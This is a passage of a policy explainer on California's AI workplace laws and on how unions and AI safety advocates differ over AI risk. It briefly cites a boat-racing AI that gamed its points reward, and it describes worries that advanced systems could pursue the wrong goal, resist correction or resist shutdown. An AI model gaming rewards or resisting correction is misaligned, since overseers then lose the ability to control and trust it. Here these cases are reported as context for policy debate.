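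Newsom vetoed the bill on October 13, 2025. He shared McNerney's concern about harm to workers, but objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", as the National Law Review quoted him. The criticism had some basis, because the notice requirement covered decisions about schedules, training and task assignments as well as dismissals. A restaurant could have had to give its staff a detailed notice about a program that suggested shifts. State Senator Steven Choi had asked for a veto partly because the bill covered low-risk software and independent contractors. New California regulations against discrimination by automated systems had taken effect less than two weeks before the veto.

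McNerney introduced another bill, SB 947, in 2026, co-sponsored by the California Labor Federation and the Teamsters. Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027.

### One worker under the two bills

Consider a warehouse worker whose scanner feeds a program that scores productivity. The program ranks her last and recommends that the company fire her.

SB 7 would have required employers to give workers written notice of a program that scored them, either 30 days before first using it or, if it was already in use, within 30 days of hiring them. The notice would have covered the data the program used, who created it, and any quota it measured. If the score was the main reason for firing a worker, a person would have had to review it along with any other relevant information, such as a supervisor's evaluations. The bill didn't specify what should happen if the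 reviewer disagreed with the score. A fired worker could have requested a copy of the last 12 months of their data.

The signed law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), requires no advance notice, so she may not learn of the program until the day she loses her job. If the company relies primarily on the score, a person must corroborate the decision. The company may not use the score to fire her if the reviewer cannot corroborate the decision or finds the score inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. This requirement is stronger than SB 7's, but the reviewer may rely on the same data that produced the score. If her scanner missed items, its records could appear to confirm the program's mistake.

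The company must then give her written notice that it relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the result. She can ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her data but has no right to a copy under this law. She can also complain to the state Labor Commissioner. Once someone establishes that the company used such software to make the decision, the company must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the score or that it followed the rules. SB 7 did not shift the burden of proof to the company.

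The worker may not find out that she has anything to challenge. A company does not have to notify her if it believes the score was only one factor among several, and without the advance notice that SB 7 would have required, she may not know that the program exists.

The penalty is $500 per violation, which a large company could easily pay. The Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can seek more in court, including punitive damages. CDF Labor Law's guide for employers, *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), also lists reinstatement among the possible remedies. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that lawmakers removed a provision that would have let workers sue for damages themselves.

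Delivery-app drivers who are independent contractors lose more from the change, because SB 7 would have covered a driver whose account the company closed based on a software recommendation, while SB 947 protects only employees. Both bills exempt workplaces where a union contract explicitly waives the law and provides its own protection from management by algorithm, so a union could replace the law's rules with terms that suit its members better.

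### The other laws of 2026

Newsom signed several related bills on the same day. SB 951 requires employers to add information about AI to the notices they must already give before mass layoffs, relocations or closures, if automation wholly or substantially caused the job losses. AB 1883 restricts AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions or collects data from their nervous systems, and AB 1331 generally bans surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Some laws he had signed earlier that month go further for particular occupations, including one that prevents California State University from replacing faculty with AI (California Federation of Labor Unions, 2026).

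SB 951 could produce useful evidence about how many layoffs AI causes, but employers themselves will have to attribute the layoffs to AI. The law does not stop them from laying off workers.

Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center told Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, that the package was "a breakthrough moment in tech policy" but that much remained to be done. Unions hope to win similar laws elsewhere. Gonzalez and Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts federation, co-chair the AFL-CIO's AI task force for its state federations. Lynch responded to the signing by calling on Massachusetts to act.

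### Why did the workplace bill pass?

The difference came from the governor's decision, not from support in the legislature. AB 316 passed the Assembly 69–4, a wider margin than SB 947's 53–14. Business opposition also continued, with the state Chamber of Commerce opposing SB 947 over compliance costs and possible penalties.

The best-documented reason is compromise. SB 947 dropped the advance notices that Newsom had criticized, and Fisher Phillips (2026), a law firm that represents employers, noted that the new bill addressed some of his concerns. Legislators reintroduced the truck bill in 2024 almost unchanged, and Newsom said its supporters rejected his amendments.

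The remaining explanations are inference. Compromise was probably easier on workplace software because an employer can add a human review and still get most of the benefit, while a driverless truck loses its main advantage if it must carry a driver. Truck developers could also test in Texas or Arizona, but a California warehouse cannot easily move its workers out of state. And Newsom could leave trucks to the DMV, whereas no single agency had comparable authority over workplace software.

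Politics may have mattered too. By September 2026 Newsom was attacking President Trump for failing to pass comprehensive federal rules on AI, and he had not ruled out running for president in 2028. "We have to do a lot more in the absence of federal leadership," he said at the signing, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). But his administration had allowed autonomous trucks on the roads only five months earlier, over the Teamsters' objections, so he had not simply moved toward labor on automation.

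## How did labor's view of AI risk differ from that of safety advocates?

Unions pressed Governor Newsom to regulate driverless trucks and workplace software, while AI safety advocates wanted him to regulate the companies that build the most powerful models. These advocates are researchers and campaign groups concerned mainly with severe harm from advanced AI, including the chance that people lose control of it. Unions worried more about how employers would use AI that worked as intended. By 2026 some organizations on each side were signing the other's statements, though they still disagreed about how much to slow the technology.

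### The AFL-CIO's position from 2023 to 2025

In August 2023, with Hollywood's writers and actors on strike, AFL-CIO President Liz Shuler called on unions to lead the effort to stop AI from eliminating jobs. She wanted workers to share the technology's benefits, but she said they feared it would "make us earn less" and "dehumanize us" (Kullgren, 2023, *Unions Must Be at Forefront of AI Battle, AFL-CIO President Says*). One example she gave was scheduling software that put expensive hotel rooms first, which made workers' shifts harder and less predictable. In a poll the federation released that day, 70 percent of workers worried that AI would replace them, and 59 percent thought a union could help.

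Two weeks later, Shuler joined Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and other executives at the first of the Senate's AI Insight Forums, closed meetings that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held to prepare for legislation. Schumer later devoted one forum to the workforce and another to "doomsday scenarios", so senators mostly discussed the two subjects separately.

The federation published its first full set of principles on October 15, 2025, as part of its "Workers First Initiative on AI". AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains eight:

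1. **Labor rights.** Employers should negotiate with unions before adopting AI. Workers who lose their jobs should get advance notice, income support and retraining.
2. **Workplace guardrails.** Workers should know what data their employer collects and have to consent to it. A person should review automated decisions, and workers should be able to appeal them.
3. **Intellectual property.** Developers should not train AI on creative work without consent and payment.
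4. **Training.** Unions and employers should run programs together, including registered apprenticeships.
5. **Research.** Publicly funded AI projects should involve workers and unions from the start.
6. **Transparency and accountability.** Workers should get clear explanations of AI decisions, and AI companies and employers should pay significant penalties for harm.
7. **Government purchasing.** Public agencies should not buy unsafe AI, and should negotiate with unions before introducing tools that affect work or services.
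8. **Civil rights and democracy.** The law should bar discriminatory systems and punish people who use AI to undermine elections.

The text does not mention extinction or loss of control over AI, but several of its demands would be familiar to a safety advocate. The federation wants testing before and during use, legal liability, and protection for whistleblowers who report harms and misuse. It also wants workers to be able to override AI decisions, especially in "life-or-death situations".

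Unions and safety advocates mean different things by human control, however. The AFL-CIO wants to stop hospitals from punishing nurses who overrule a program. It assumes that nurses can overrule the program, while safety advocates worry about systems that people might not be able to overrule.

Other unions took positions similar to the federation's. *An Alternative Vision for the Future of Tech and Work*, from the UC Berkeley Labor Center, analyzed 19 statements, frameworks and resolutions from 17 unions and worker organizations. It found that none called for an outright ban on AI or other digital technology. It identified four common themes: rules against harmful uses, a say for workers in adopting and designing technology, better jobs with shared productivity gains, and concern for society beyond the workplace. The last theme covered the environment, inequality, democracy and critical thinking.

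The sample could include only organizations that had put their views in writing. The International Longshoremen's Association, whose contract bans fully automated port equipment, had made little public comment on AI by October 2025, as Mills Rodrigo noted. Labor's published statements may therefore understate how strongly some unions oppose automation.

### What the safety advocates asked for

Safety advocates made their case through short open letters. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked AI labs in a letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That May, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Leading AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and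 Anthropic signed it.

On October 22, 2025, a week after the AFL-CIO announced its principles, the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably. The statement's organizers feared harms ranging from job losses and weaker civil liberties to human extinction, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026).

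Safety advocates had been concerned about jobs from the start. The 2023 pause letter included the question, "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" Safety advocates differed from labor in their belief that AI could do enormous damage without anyone intending it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, an analysis for lawmakers, illustrates this with an AI system that learned to play a boat-racing video game. Its developers rewarded it for points, and it learned to score more by circling a harbor, hitting other boats and catching fire than by winning the race. Safety advocates worried that a much more capable system, running something important, could pursue the wrong goal in the same way and resist correction.

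The AFL-CIO blames AI's harms on employers who use it to cut jobs, speed up work or spy on organizers, and on politicians who let them. Safety advocates also blame companies, but for racing to build systems that nobody knows how to control.

Because they disagree about causes, the two groups also disagree about who should decide. The AFL-CIO would give workers a say through bargaining, public research projects and government purchasing. The superintelligence statement would make development depend on scientists' agreement and public support, with no special role for workers. Both groups cite polls as evidence of public support, sometimes loosely. The Future of Life Institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently because only 5 percent of those polled supported the status quo of unregulated development. In the same poll, 64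 percent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, which is a more direct measure of public opinion.

Labor mostly wants conditions on how employers use AI, while safety advocates propose in their letters to stop companies from building certain systems at all.

### What did "existential" mean?

Safety advocates use "existential risk" to mean a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. Labor leaders have used "existential" more loosely. At the launch of the 2025 principles, Lorena Gonzalez, head of the California Labor Federation, said that "unregulated AI poses an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity", according to the AFL-CIO.

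Gonzalez did not describe any way that AI might threaten humanity as a whole, although the remark sounds like a warning of extinction when read alone. Gonzalez went on to criticize technology companies for seeking deregulation and for building systems that harm workers. In 2026, Gonzalez and Shuler held a press conference in Sacramento on the "existential risks that AI poses to workers". *Federation*, a report from the AFL-CIO's Maritime Trades Department, shows that they meant lost or worse jobs, and threats to safety, privacy and rights. The Teamsters similarly called California's truck rules an existential threat to jobs.

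Gonzalez's remark is therefore weak evidence that labor had adopted the safety advocates' view. Her federation's endorsement of a state bill on catastrophic AI risk a month earlier is better evidence.

### Unions and California's AI safety bills

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote two bills on frontier models, the most powerful AI systems at any given time. Senate Bill (SB) 1047 would have required developers of these models to adopt safety protocols before training, build in a way to shut down a model, and submit to outside audits. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 but signed its successor, SB 53, a year later.

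SB 53 relies on disclosure. The largest developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) describes such risks as events causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

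Few unions took a position on SB 1047 at first. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, an analysis prepared for an April 2024 hearing, lists dozens of supporters, including AI safety groups and startups, but only one union body, the state's District Council of Iron Workers. The California Labor Federation was not on the list. By the time the bill reached Governor Newsom that September, the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA had also backed it.

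Labor support for SB 53 was broader. The California Labor Federation, SEIU California and the Iron Workers council endorsed it, as did the Future of Life Institute and other safety groups. The Teamsters, CWA and the teachers' unions did not appear under their own names, though the state federation may have spoken for some of them. Neither analysis lists a union among the opponents, who were mostly business and technology associations. One opponent, the Chamber of Progress, said SB 1047 made developers guard against "nightmare scenarios for which there is no basis in reality".

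The SB 53 analyses do not give the unions' reasons, but the bill gave labor organizations three seats on the group designing its planned public computing cluster for AI research. Its whistleblower protections could also help workers at AI companies, although they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That is far narrower than the AFL-CIO's demand to protect any worker who reports harm or misuse.

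Labor endorsed SB 53, but its agenda still differed from that of safety advocates. In the same session, the California Labor Federation also promoted SB 7, a bill on automated discipline and firing that Newsom vetoed two weeks after signing SB 53.

### The fight over federal preemption

Unions and safety advocates had a more obvious common interest in avoiding federal preemption, in which a federal rule overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. Both groups were making more progress in state legislatures than in Congress.

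In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. The Teamsters called the proposal a "power grab by Big Tech", and SMART, a union of sheet metal and transportation workers, said it would have left technology companies with little accountability. Safety groups such as Encode, a youth-led organization that co-sponsored SB 53, also campaigned against it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision. Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* credited pushback from state leaders and consumer advocates, so unions and safety groups cannot take sole credit.

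Supporters of preemption argued that one national rule would be easier to follow than 50 state rules. Industry associations had made a similar case against SB 1047, warning of "a patchwork of inconsistent AI regulations". Some policymakers also feared that regulation would help China overtake the United States. The White House was more receptive to these arguments. In December 2025, after Congress had again declined to block state laws, President Trump directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge them in court.

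### Signing each other's statements

A few weeks later, the Future of Life Institute brought together religious groups, conservatives, progressives and unions in New Orleans to agree on principles. The group released the resulting *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) in March. Its supporters included the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the AFT and SAG-AFTRA, according to Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026).

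One of the declaration's 33 principles repeats the conditional ban on superintelligence almost word for word. Others call for off-switches and oppose systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves without human direction or resist shutdown. These demands went well beyond the AFL-CIO's own principles from five months earlier.

Signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* agree only with "the spirit" of its principles, and its website does not list the AFL-CIO itself as an endorser. The federation's Tech Institute, which Shuler created in 2021 to work on technology, did sign, but its signature does not commit the federation or its 60-odd affiliates to a ban.

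Safety advocates also supported labor in turn. In spring 2026, 40 organizations sent Congress a letter asking it to put workers at the center of federal AI legislation. The signers included the AFL-CIO, CWA, SEIU, the AFT and the Tech Institute, which helped lead the effort. Two groups that campaign on AI safety, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, also signed. The Future of Life Institute added its name after the letter was sent, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026).

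The signers wanted a national minimum standard that states could exceed. They complained that the Senate had yet to consider comprehensive legislation, nearly two years after a bipartisan group of senators published a roadmap for AI policy.

Each document leaves out what the other side cares about most. The declaration supports "shared prosperity" and democratic decisions about work, but does not mention unions or collective bargaining. The letter covers discrimination, surveillance and workers' livelihoods, but not superintelligence or loss of control. Both camps could therefore sign without giving anything up or putting much effort into the other's main demand.

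### Data centers and the limits of the alliance

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt data center construction until federal safeguards were in place. A halt would have hurt some unions badly. Because companies need huge data centers to train frontier models, it could also slow the AI race that safety advocates want to stop.

Shuler sounded close to the safety advocates when she appeared with Sanders in April. She called the race to advance AI without protections for people "reckless and dangerous", according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*. In June, however, she rejected the moratorium, saying that AI needed guardrails but that halting construction was the wrong way to get them. Chrissy Lynch of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO and other leaders took the same position at the federation's convention that month.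 In Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*, Lynch argued that hospitals and universities need data centers and that companies can build them responsibly.

Construction jobs were a large part of the reason. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers drafted a social media post for members saying that bans "would eliminate good-paying union jobs". The president of North America's Building Trades Unions attended the groundbreaking in Michigan for a giant OpenAI and Oracle data center that many local residents opposed.

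Other unions supported the moratorium, including National Nurses United, the American Association of University Professors and the Association of Flight Attendants (Truthout, 2026). The nurses' co-president called data center growth a crisis for public health, the environment and workers' rights. Sanders's chief political adviser, Faiz Shakir, argued that temporary construction work would be a poor trade for many lost long-term jobs.

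Shakir's argument depends on how many jobs AI eventually replaces, which nobody knows. Electricians have to weigh certain construction work against uncertain wider job losses. A federation that represents both electricians and the office workers AI might replace will find it hard to support a pause, even if its leaders think the AI race is reckless.

### The arguments between the two camps

The most common complaint against safety advocates is that they neglect harms already happening. Soon after the 2023 pause letter, the AI researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell criticized it for focusing on hypothetical dangers and ignoring existing harms such as the exploitation of workers. They were not speaking for unions, but the criticism fits labor's priorities, since a ban on superintelligence would not help a warehouse worker who loses her job because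 of a faulty score.

Safety advocates can reply that concern about current harms does not rule out concern about catastrophic ones. In a 2024 letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), current and former employees of frontier AI companies warned of risks ranging from deeper inequality to human extinction. The committee's later analysis of SB 53 acknowledged that loss of control was less established than harms such as bias and job displacement. It also cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that if capabilities advance suddenly, it may be too late to respond by the time there is proof.

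Labor's largest fear, mass job loss, is also partly a forecast. Workers already faced surveillance and automated discipline by October 2025, but the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, had found no clear disruption to the overall labor market in the nearly three years since ChatGPT's release. Unions that ask for protection from mass job loss before it happens are making the same kind of argument as safety advocates, but about a less extreme outcome.

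The main safety objection to labor's program is that it starts too late. A union bargains when an employer wants to introduce a system. A dangerous model could cause harm before then, inside the company that built it and before any customer had bought it. Liability penalties can compensate the victims of an accident, but they would also come too late in a catastrophe that nobody survived.

The AFL-CIO's proposals partly address the risk that developers cannot control their models. It wants testing before use and penalties for AI companies, and large penalties would give developers a reason to be careful. Workers may also notice failures that developers miss. But the federation has not explained what should happen if tests show that a developer cannot control a model, and it has not endorsed the ban that its Tech Institute supported.
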